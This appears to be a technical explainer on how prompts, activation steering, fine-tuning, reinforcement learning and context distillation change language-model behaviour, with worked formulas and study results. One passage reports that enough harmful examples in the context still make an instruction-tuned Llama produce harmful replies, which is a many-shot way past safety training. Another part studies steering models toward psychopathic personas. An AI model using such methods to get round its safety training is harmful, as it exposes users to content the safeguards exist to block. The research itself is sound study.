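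Genewein and colleagues argue that these limits hold at any scale because even an ideal predictor has them. The argument is convincing when the prior is known, but a large model's pretraining distribution is known only implicitly, so it can be hard to tell whether a task is substantially new to the model. They also warn that real models may differ from an ideal Bayesian predictor because of limited data or capacity, imperfect training, or unfamiliar inputs.

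### Good prompts can be hard to find

When a good prompt exists, it may look nothing like the behaviour it brings out. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a predictor trained on just two coins, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time. The best prompt for making it predict like the 70% coin is all heads, rather than the more natural choice of a sequence with 70% heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, while each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Starting from even odds, seven heads and three tails give odds of about 339 to 1, while ten heads give about 276,000 to 1.

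Wenliang and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-3, on film reviews and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many prompts meant to lead to positive or negative reviews. The prompts that worked best did not always express the intended sentiment. Identifying the best prompt with a 50% chance of success took about 1,700 reviews, whereas automatic prompt searches typically use about 200 examples per batch.

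Missing the best prompt may reduce performance only slightly, since others can be almost as good. It matters more when someone wants to know what a model can do. A tester who tries ten sensible prompts has found only a lower bound on the model's capability, because a better prompt may exist.

Wenliang and colleagues describe their binary sequences as a drastic simplification of language. They also did not fully study the effects of training after pretraining, which matter a great deal in a chatbot.

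### How much a prompt can store

A prompt needs little information to select a task the model already knows, but much more to supply a long list of arbitrary answers. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* proves a limit on how many such answers a prompt can hold.

The proof is a counting argument. Very similar prompts lead to very similar outputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable patterns of behaviour. Suppose each position in the prompt has 1,000 distinguishable settings and each question has ten possible answers. A prompt with ten positions then has 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, distinguishable settings, which equals the number of possible lists of answers to 30 questions. For 33 questions there are 10³³ possible lists, so prompts of that length can produce at most one in a thousand of them.

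For a real transformer, let p be the length of the prompt, m the length of each answer, r the largest size of a token's vector and ε the permitted error. Let L be the most the output can change when the input changes by one unit. The number of question-and-answer pairs that a prompt can reliably store is then at most about

(p/m) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

Beyond that, the share of possible answer lists that some prompt can produce shrinks exponentially. The amount a prompt can store therefore grows at most in proportion to its length, and the same bound applies to soft prompts. The length of a plain list of questions and answers is also proportional to the number of items, so no encoding can improve on that rate of growth.

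The paper also proves that storage is limited, however long the prompt becomes. The proof treats a very long prompt as a blend of vectors in certain proportions, and a transformer with fixed precision can distinguish only a limited number of blends.

The paper links this result to the poor performance of language models on long contexts, but the connection is loose. The ceiling in its formula grows exponentially with the number of entries in each token's vector, so for a model with thousands of entries it would be far beyond anything a real prompt could contain. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show whether working models fail for this reason or a more ordinary one.

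### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) applied the Bayesian account to chat models. They filled the context with questions answered as a persona, such as a psychopath, would answer them, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question that way.

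They combined this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. To get the vector, they averaged the activations for answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average for answers that don't. In their account, examples in the context add evidence, while steering changes the prior by the same amount whatever the context contains.

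Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the log of the prior odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets how much evidence the examples provide. A positive α makes later examples count for less. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

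Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, so that b is −9.2. To keep the example simple, leave out steering, set α to zero and let each example add 1.5:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% |
| 3 | −4.7 | 0.9% |
| 5 | −1.7 | 15% |
| 6 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 7 | 1.3 | 78% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 99.7% |

The evidence builds up steadily, but the behaviour appears quite suddenly. Three examples seem to do almost nothing, and the seventh takes the persona past even odds. Steering worth 3 units would bring the crossing forward to the fifth example. With α at 0.5 and no steering, the evidence would grow with the square root of N, and the crossing would not come until example 38. In general, the log-odds reach zero at

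N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a certain statement. They used up to 128 examples and 33 steering strengths, fitted the formula on some strengths and predicted the results for others. Within the range where steering worked normally, the correlation between predictions and results was 0.98. The correlation for the crossing point was 0.97.

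The formula did about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It also worked when the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news, with a correlation of 0.96. For traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and the answers moved towards a 50–50 split between yes and no, even with many examples in the context. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues note that they studied only two-way choices, used one method of making steering vectors and fitted average behaviour rather than individual answers.

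A formula with four adjustable numbers can fit many S-shaped curves, so the high correlations are not strong evidence that the models carry out Bayesian inference. Stronger evidence is that examples and steering add together in log-odds, as the account predicts. *Belief* here only means a probability inferred from the model's behaviour. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) notes that a pretrained model has no known prior over personas and no exact posterior to compare with its behaviour.

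### Does fine-tuning only change the prior?

Since b comes from training, fine-tuning could be interpreted as a further change to b, though Bigelow and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models. If this interpretation is right, a behaviour that fine-tuning has suppressed should return at full strength once the prompt contains enough examples of it.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested a version of this idea. In its simplest form, their formula gives the probability of the next example of a behaviour, after n examples, as

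(P₁ⁿ⁺¹·ρ₁ + P₂ⁿ⁺¹·ρ₂) / (P₁ⁿ·ρ₁ + P₂ⁿ·ρ₂)

Here P₁ is the probability of each example under the suppressed behaviour, and P₂ is its probability under the model's ordinary behaviour. ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two priors.

Suppose P₁ is 0.8 and P₂ is 0.2, so that each example multiplies the odds by four. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the suppressed behaviour passes even odds at the fifth example. If fine-tuning lowers the prior odds to 1 to 1,000,000, it passes even odds only five examples later, at the tenth, and the probability still levels off at 80%. If fine-tuning also reduced P₁ to 0.5, the probability would level off at 50%. The curve of probability against number of examples can therefore indicate whether training changed the prior or the knowledge behind the behaviour.

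Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on just one. Light fine-tuning shifted the prior sharply towards that source but left the models' knowledge of the others mostly intact. More fine-tuning also degraded that knowledge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed what the models knew about every source, including the preferred one, and the formula fitted the results less well.

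Arora and colleagues then compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. The trained version started with a lower prior for harmful replies, but enough harmful examples in the context still made it produce them. They conclude that the training changed the prior but not the underlying knowledge, perhaps because it used so little computing power compared with pretraining.

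This evidence comes from one pair of fairly small models from 2024. Curves with no Bayesian basis fitted the data from real models about as well, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

A more direct example of a weight change acting like a change of prior comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Starting a base model's answer with a certain short string made it better at mathematics problems. The experimenters then edited one weight matrix to make the model more likely to write that opening by itself. The edit was

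ΔW ∝ G·C⁻¹

where G is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the opening, and C describes the inputs the matrix receives from ordinary text. Multiplying by the inverse of C limits the effect on other writing. In both Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, the edited model was nearly as accurate as the original model with the opening supplied. The edit made a useful first step more likely, and abilities already in the weights did most of the rest.

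A change of prior cannot account for everything that fine-tuning does. In its *persona selection model*, a summary of the work by Marks and colleagues, Anthropic says it is less confident about how complete the account is, and asks whether later training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. A clearer exception is the counting task that Petrov and colleagues' model could learn from a LoRA update but not from a prefix. If the model had not already learned this task, the update had no prior to raise.

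## What training stores in the weights: new abilities and new defaults

The transformer that Petrov and colleagues trained couldn't count until its weights changed. GPT-4.1 could already write French, and fine-tuning made it do so by default. Gradient descent produced both results, so knowing that a model was trained doesn't tell us whether it gained an ability or began using an old one more often.

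### How repetition becomes a stored answer

Consider a single weight matrix W that turns an input vector x into a score for each possible answer. Let p be the list of probabilities the model gives the answers, and let t be a list with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other. One step of gradient descent on this example replaces W with

W + η(t − p)xᵀ

where η is the step size. The step raises the score of the correct answer and lowers the others, and it is larger when the model found the correct answer less likely. What it adds to W has rank one, like the patch that Dherin and colleagues derived for a prompt, but this addition stays in W.

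Suppose there are two possible answers, x has length 1, η is 1 and the correct answer starts with a probability of 1%. Training on the same example five times raises that probability to 7%, 32%, 65%, 79% and then 85%. The first step raises the correct answer's score relative to the other answer's by 1.98. If a prompt had already made the correct answer 98% likely, the first step would have raised this relative score by only 0.04. Russin and colleagues describe this trade-off.

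The step also changes the scores for any other input x′, by η(t − p) times the dot product of x and x′. The stored answer therefore spreads to inputs that produce similar activations, while inputs with unrelated activations are unaffected. In a deep network many layers change at once, and it is hard to predict which inputs the network will treat as similar.

### When a model uses stored answers instead of its context

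A model that has stored an answer may still find a different one in its context. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, treat the choice as a competition between two predictors:

f = α·g + (1 − α)·h

The in-weight predictor g takes only the question as input and stores a separate answer for each one. The in-context predictor h averages the labels of the examples in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the question. The gate α is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ for each input. The model uses only the stored answer when α is 1 and only the context when α is 0.

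The two predictors fail for different reasons. With C possible labels and N training examples of a given question, the avoidable part of g's error is about

((C − 1)/2) × log(N)/N

With ten labels this is 1.04 after ten examples, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. More training doesn't reduce h's error in the same way, because that error has a floor that depends on how many context examples are irrelevant. In one setting that Chan and colleagues plot, four of the eight context examples are irrelevant and the floor is about 0.13. The stored answer therefore becomes better after roughly 200 examples of the question. The context remains better for a question that comes up only a few times in training.

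The gate can learn this without a separate test set, because each new training example tests both predictors before they learn from it. The gate can then move α towards whichever predictor has the lower total error so far on that input. Chan and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient methods can learn such a gate, and that its average error approaches that of the better predictor.

Noise in the labels can favour either a stored answer or copying from the context. Suppose a question has a usual label, but each example independently shows the other label 10% of the time. A stored answer that always gives the usual label is wrong 10% of the time. Copying the label of one context example is wrong 18% of the time, because it fails whenever exactly one of the copied label and the correct label has flipped. If the same flip affects both, copying is always right.

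### Testing the gate

Chan and colleagues tested these predictions on a two-layer transformer. Its inputs were noisy versions of ten patterns. Five of the patterns were common and made up 90% of the data, and the other five were rare. One labelled example came before each question, and 90% of the time it showed the same pattern as the question. At test time, the researchers shifted all the labels by one place, so that the answer stored in the weights was wrong and the label in the context was right.

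With little training data, the transformer followed the context. As the training set grew towards a million examples, it switched to stored answers, first for common patterns and later for rare ones. After about 1,000 examples, the first layer attended mainly to the label in the context, but after about a million it attended mainly to the question.

Noisier patterns were harder to memorise, and with enough noise the transformer never stopped using the context. Increasing the number of rare patterns from five to 95 made it stop using the context later.

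The gating theory did less well on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. With very noisy images, the main transformer lost its in-context learning even though a model trained to rely on stored answers never became more accurate than one trained to use the context. The theory doesn't predict this loss. When a relevant example was always present and both strategies could solve the task perfectly, in-context learning lasted through millions of training steps on the artificial patterns but weakened on Omniglot.

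Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live. Half paired real names and cities, and half paired invented ones. Training raised the probability the model gave "Kingston" as the answer to "Where does Kaitlyn live?" from below 0.1% to nearly 100%. The model learned all four real pairs and two of the four invented ones.

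They then put a contradictory statement before each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg". The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice and produced a garbled name twice. It nearly always followed the context when the contradictory city was Toronto.

The test is very small, and the garbled names suggest that fine-tuning also made the model worse at copying strange words. But the test shows that memorising a few answers can make a language model less responsive to its context, and that the result depends on how familiar the competing text is.

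### Why in-context learning can fade during training

In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can appear early in training and later disappear. Many later explanations attribute this to competition between two circuits, one that uses the context and one that memorises. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) proposes a more general trade-off between a solution's accuracy and its complexity. It points out that the ability also fades in models that never develop induction heads, the attention heads that copy from earlier text, which many of the circuit explanations rely on.

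The newest explanation is in Turnbull and Simon (2026). *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* argues that the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorised one. Its models learn to fit straight-line relationships. Each context contains several pairs of x and y from one relationship, and the model must predict y for a new x. The models are trained on a fixed set of relationships and tested on new ones.

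Suppose training included only lines through zero with slopes of −1 and 1, and a new context contains the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The general solution fits a line to the points and estimates a slope of about 0.48, slightly below the true 0.5 because it allows for noise. The memorised solution uses the points only to choose between the two training slopes, and gives 1 because that slope fits them better. This solution has the lowest possible error on the training relationships, so training should eventually reach it.

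Turnbull and Simon analysed kernel machines, simple models that learn how to combine a fixed set of features. They found three stages:

- The model uses the average of the training relationships, whatever the context contains.
- It learns a simple formula that combines the examples in the context, which works on new relationships too.
- It adds more complicated terms that pull its answer towards the nearest training relationship.

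In-context learning works best at the end of the middle stage. It then fades as the model fits the training data more closely, and this fading can happen without competing circuits.

If this is right, whether a transformer keeps generalising depends on how closely the training relationships resemble a bell-shaped distribution, and having many of them helps mainly because a large random sample usually has a more regular shape. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 relationships. They kept the number, average and spread the same and changed only the kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a bell curve. Transformers trained on an ordinary random sample memorised soonest, and those trained on a sample with 30% of the usual excess kurtosis took longer to do so. Those trained on a sample with no excess kurtosis continued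 to generalise throughout training.

That experiment is good evidence for the theory, because an account based only on the number of relationships would predict no difference. But the study covers only straight-line fitting, and Turnbull and Simon leave natural language to future work.

### Adding an ability or changing when the model uses it

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, by Samyak Jain and colleagues (2023), reports experiments on whether fine-tuning adds abilities. The researchers used small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They wrote some as programs, such as one that counts a certain letter, and compiled the programs into weights. They trained others on artificial text. They then fine-tuned the models on a related task and examined what had happened to the original ability.

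In experiments by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuned models often appeared to have lost an earlier ability, but probes could still read the relevant information from their activations. Removing a few units or briefly training the model further could restore the original behaviour. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had usually added a thin "wrapper" around the old ability, changing when the model used it. The wrapper was thicker when the old ability was of little use for the new task or the learning rate was higher.

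These were toy models, and a wrapper is only one possible outcome. Fine-tuning on ordinary text can store a fact the model could not have known, such as an invented person's home town. With complicated skills, it is harder to tell whether training has added a new ability or made an existing one the default, and the main dispute since 2025 has been about reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning ability?

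Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers often makes models much more accurate at mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the trained models can solve any problems that their base models cannot.

They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Imagine a test with two problems, A and B:

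| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made this model 20 times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve B at all.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They compared Llama and Qwen base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and ran similar tests on programming and on problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share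 solved within 256 attempts fell.

A model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. They also found that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions. When they increased the randomness of the trained model's sampling so that its answers were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each one (large k).

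The way training assigns credit helps explain this. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is right, it scores about +2.65 and each wrong attempt scores −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore cannot learn from problems just beyond its reach. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a success.

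Training can give a model new abilities by improving the steps of a solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training on easier problems raises the figure for each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even though the model never needed a correct solution to the full problem during training.

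Wang and colleagues invented four systems of algebra, trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse as the average reward went up, which agrees with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

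Their five-step example is weaker than they suggest. They treat a success rate of 0.24% as an inability because 128 attempts would produce no success, but at that rate a set of 128 attempts would include at least one success about 27% of the time, and a set of 1,024 about 92% of the time. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the base model could already solve the problem. The argument is much stronger with ten steps. The base model's chance of success on each attempt is then about six in a million, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail, while the trained model would succeed on about 3% of attempts.

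Cai and colleagues pushed models past the limit. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every problem 256 times to find those at the edge of what it could solve. They then trained it on teacher-written solutions to about 20 of these problems before applying reinforcement learning. Across five models, this method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The teacher's solutions added outside information, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions expands the range of problems a model can solve.

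In these studies, reinforcement learning mostly raised the odds of solutions that the base model could already produce. On long problems, this can take a model from never succeeding to succeeding regularly. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the model is allowed. The models were small by current standards, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model when both are allowed many attempts. Some later work reports that it can.

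### The same information in the context and in the weights

Even when training clearly adds a new fact, a model may be less able to use it than if it had read the same fact in a prompt. The best-known example is the "reversal curse", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can say what Barrington directed, but it fails when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

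People often describe the reversal curse as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names does not always give a valid statement. For example, "a dog is a mammal" doesn't imply that a mammal is a dog, so a fair test has to ask for something the original fact implies.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its context. In one test, the model was given a description of one of Berglund's fictional celebrities and had to choose the right name from four. On reversed questions, it scored close to 100% with the documents in context and close to zero after fine-tuning.

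Fine-tuning made the model score below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions. The model learned to produce those names after any description, and it chose them every time. This stored default overrode whatever it had learned about the right person.

A model with the sentence in its context doesn't have this problem. Its attention can find the film title and copy the name next to it, so the order of the question makes little difference.

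Context had a smaller advantage in other tests, including one with invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In another, Lampinen and colleagues built a large family tree of animals and objects with made-up names, and fine-tuning produced some correct reversals. Other facts in the training data may have provided another route to the answer. For example, learning that eagles have wings could help a model associate eagles with birds even if it only ever saw "birds include eagles". When the training data gave just one fact about a category, both methods did poorly at inferring what followed from it.

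These experiments used one model and mostly made-up words, and in-context learning does not always work better than fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages made of strings of symbols that follow a grammar. They tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings that almost followed the grammar. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on strings from different languages. The results of in-context learning also varied much more between models and depended on which symbols the language used.

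The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. Gradient descent directly optimizes a model to produce more strings like those in its training data, which is what learning a grammar involves, but reversing a fact requires an answer the model was never trained to give.

### Why the reverse link is missing, and attempts to add it

The update rule for a single matrix shows how this happens. Suppose a model trains on "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". The matrix has a column for each input and a row for each answer. Training raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row, and the one in Carol's column and Dan's row. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on Bob's column, which training didn't change, so Alice and Carol get the same score. Ma, Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive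 Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026).

The most direct remedy is to add the missing statements to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues put the documents in a language model's context and had it write out what followed from them, including reversals. They then fine-tuned Gemini on both the originals and the additions. The fine-tuned model reversed the celebrity facts about as well as in-context learning did, and it did better in several other tests. Writing the additions takes extra computation, and somebody has to anticipate which kinds of inference the model will need.

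Ma and colleagues found a cheaper trick. They added sentences that seem to say nothing, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In simplified form, the part of the matrix for Alice and Bob then looks like this:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Alice | 1 | q |
| Answer: Bob | 1 | 1 |

The husband sentence sets the lower left entry and the name sentences set the diagonal. Nothing in the data sets q, the link from Bob back to Alice. But gradient descent on this type of model tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours simple patterns. For this matrix the nuclear norm is

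√(3 + q² + 2|1 − q|)

It falls from about 2.24 when q is 0 to its minimum of 2 when q is 1, so the simplest matrix that fits the data contains the reverse link. The proof also assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband". In a pretrained language model with one billion weights, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50%.

Another approach hides words during training and makes the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two forms of it. One used BERT-style models, which can look at the words on both sides of a gap. The other used ordinary left-to-right models, which saw a sentence with gaps followed by the complete sentence. Most facts appeared in both directions in training, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one. Standard training scored near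 zero, and the two forms of masking did better:

| Test | BERT-style masking | Left-to-right masking | Either, never hiding the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", the first name is Barrington's, which is also the answer to the reversed question. If training never required the model to predict that name, masking did nothing for reversals. (The first two columns are harder to compare, since most of the tests used a much larger left-to-right model than the BERT-style one.)

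Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the activations to see whether masking had produced a single representation of each fact that worked in both directions. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts, and which pairs it confused them with depended on the training method. The models seemed to have stored the two directions separately, though they may be linked in a more complicated way. If the directions are stored separately, a developer who trains a model on a fact may have to train each way of using it, whereas a model that reads the fact in its context can often work out the reverse when asked.

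## Turning a prompt into a weight change

A model that reads a fact in its context can sometimes do more with it than a model trained on the same fact. Context distillation takes advantage of this. The developer records how the model responds with a text in its context, then trains it to respond the same way without the text.

Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context, as Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context will almost certainly continue with 64. A model fine-tuned on that list doesn't give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it picks up the pattern quickly once somebody begins counting. Similarly, fine-tuning on the sentence "Answer in French" would mainly make a model more likely to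 write that sentence.

### Context distillation step by step

Researchers call the model with the prompt the teacher and the model that learns to do without it the student. They often start as identical copies. In the basic method, the developer does the following:

1. Put the prompt u in front of many ordinary requests x, and let the teacher reply.
2. At each position in a reply, record the probabilities the teacher gives to the possible next tokens.
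3. Remove u, show the student the same request and the same reply so far, and compute its probabilities.
4. Adjust the student's weights θ′ to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y))

It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Context distillation looks for the θ′ that minimises the average, over the requests, of

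D( P_θ(· | u, x) ‖ P_θ′(· | x) )

Suppose the prompted teacher starts a reply in French 90% of the time and in English 10% of the time, while the student starts in French 20% of the time and in English 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training raises the student to 80% French, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero at 90% French, so the student also learns to start in English as often as the teacher does.

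For a single matrix, the update is the same as the one given earlier for stored answers, except that t now contains the teacher's probabilities instead of a 1 for the correct answer and 0s for the rest.

### From the first assistants to Prompt Baking

Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation as a way to make an assistant using few resources. Their prompt contained fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. It took up space in the context and used computing power for every reply, so they distilled it into models of up to 52 billion weights. The larger distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. People who compared replies from both preferred the prompted models about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the replies worse.

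*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. For turning questions into database queries, distilling the examples worked 9% better than training on them directly. Distilling several prompts also made it possible to use more examples than fit in the context at once.

In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to apply the same objective to many kinds of prompt. Baking a prompt into the weights often took as little as five minutes. They baked in worked examples for six tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and the model's accuracy without the examples in its prompt was within 1.4 percentage points of the original model's accuracy with them. When they stopped training early on an instruction to be sad, the model wrote moderately sad replies rather than switching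 between neutral and very sad ones.

They also baked in two news reports about the arrest and release of Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, and wrote 20 questions about them. The original model scored 5%. It scored 80% with both reports in its prompt and 77.5% with both in its weights. The gap was larger for a single report. The arrest report gave 65% in the prompt and 55% in the weights, and the release report gave 70% and 57.5%.

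### Training on the student's own replies

In the basic method, the student is trained on replies the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own replies, which may contain mistakes the teacher would not have made. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student instead writes the replies, without the prompt. The teacher, with the prompt, then gives its probabilities at each position, and training reduces D(student ‖ teacher), the reverse of the divergence used in the basic method.

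The direction matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 49.5% to each of two good openings and 1% to a bad one. One student spreads its probability evenly over all three, while another gives 98% to one good opening and 1% to each of the others:

| Student | D(teacher ‖ student) | D(student ‖ teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One good opening | 1.59 | 0.63 |

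The usual direction favours the even spread, which produces the bad opening a third of the time, while the reverse direction favours the student that uses one good opening, with less variety.

Ye and colleagues compared the methods on 500 medical questions, using a system prompt written for the task:

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Basic distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
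| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The distilled models outscored the prompted originals they learned from, even though they had no prompt in the test. Ye and colleagues found similar gains in mathematics and simple games, and noted that the distilled model also trains on problems the original never saw. Distillation therefore gives the model extra practice as well as training the prompt's effect into its weights, and these scores don't separate the two effects.

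Some of the differences are also small. In the puzzle game Sokoban, on-policy distillation scored 53.9% and the basic method 51.6%, a gap of three games out of 128. For the mathematics and games, Ye and colleagues reported the version of each model that did best on the test, which tends to inflate the scores. Freezing the teacher made a much larger difference. When the teacher changed along with the student, the Sokoban score was only 18.8%.

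### Generating the weight change from the text

These methods all need a new training run for each prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a hypernetwork, a second network that takes a text as input and produces a LoRA adapter for it in one pass. The developer first trains the hypernetwork on many texts with the context-distillation objective, so that the language model with the adapter answers as it would with the text in its context. This training takes most of the computation, and converting each new text afterwards takes little.

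Later hypernetworks build the adapter differently. The one in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) produces the changes for all layers together, whereas Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer independently. *Internalizer* (2026) makes most of the hypernetwork independent of the language model, so a developer can move it to a new model by replacing thin input and output layers.

### Thought patching

The rank-one theorem of Dherin and colleagues suggests a way to calculate a weight change without gradient descent, but it gives a different patch for every token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, combine these into one patch per layer that stays the same for all tokens. They call the method thought patching. For a few examples of a task, it works as follows:

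1. Run the original model on the instruction, the input and the answer. At each layer, record the attention step's output A_i for each token i of the input and answer.
2. Run the model being patched on the same input and answer without the instruction, and record the output a_i.
3. Subtract to get the attention difference, δ_i = A_i − a_i.
4. Average the differences over all n tokens. The result, (1/n) Σ δ_i, is the thought vector.
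5. Find the matrix M that minimises Σ ‖M a_i − W δ_i‖², where W is the first weight matrix of the feed-forward step. This is the thought matrix.
6. Add both to the layer's weights, scaled by a chosen step size, and go on to the next layer.

The vector replaces what the instruction would have added to the running list through attention. Activation steering often relies on the same kind of average. The matrix makes the feed-forward step respond as if that addition were there. If the vectors a_i point in enough different directions, the least-squares solution is

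M = (Σ W δ_i a_iᵀ) (Σ a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹

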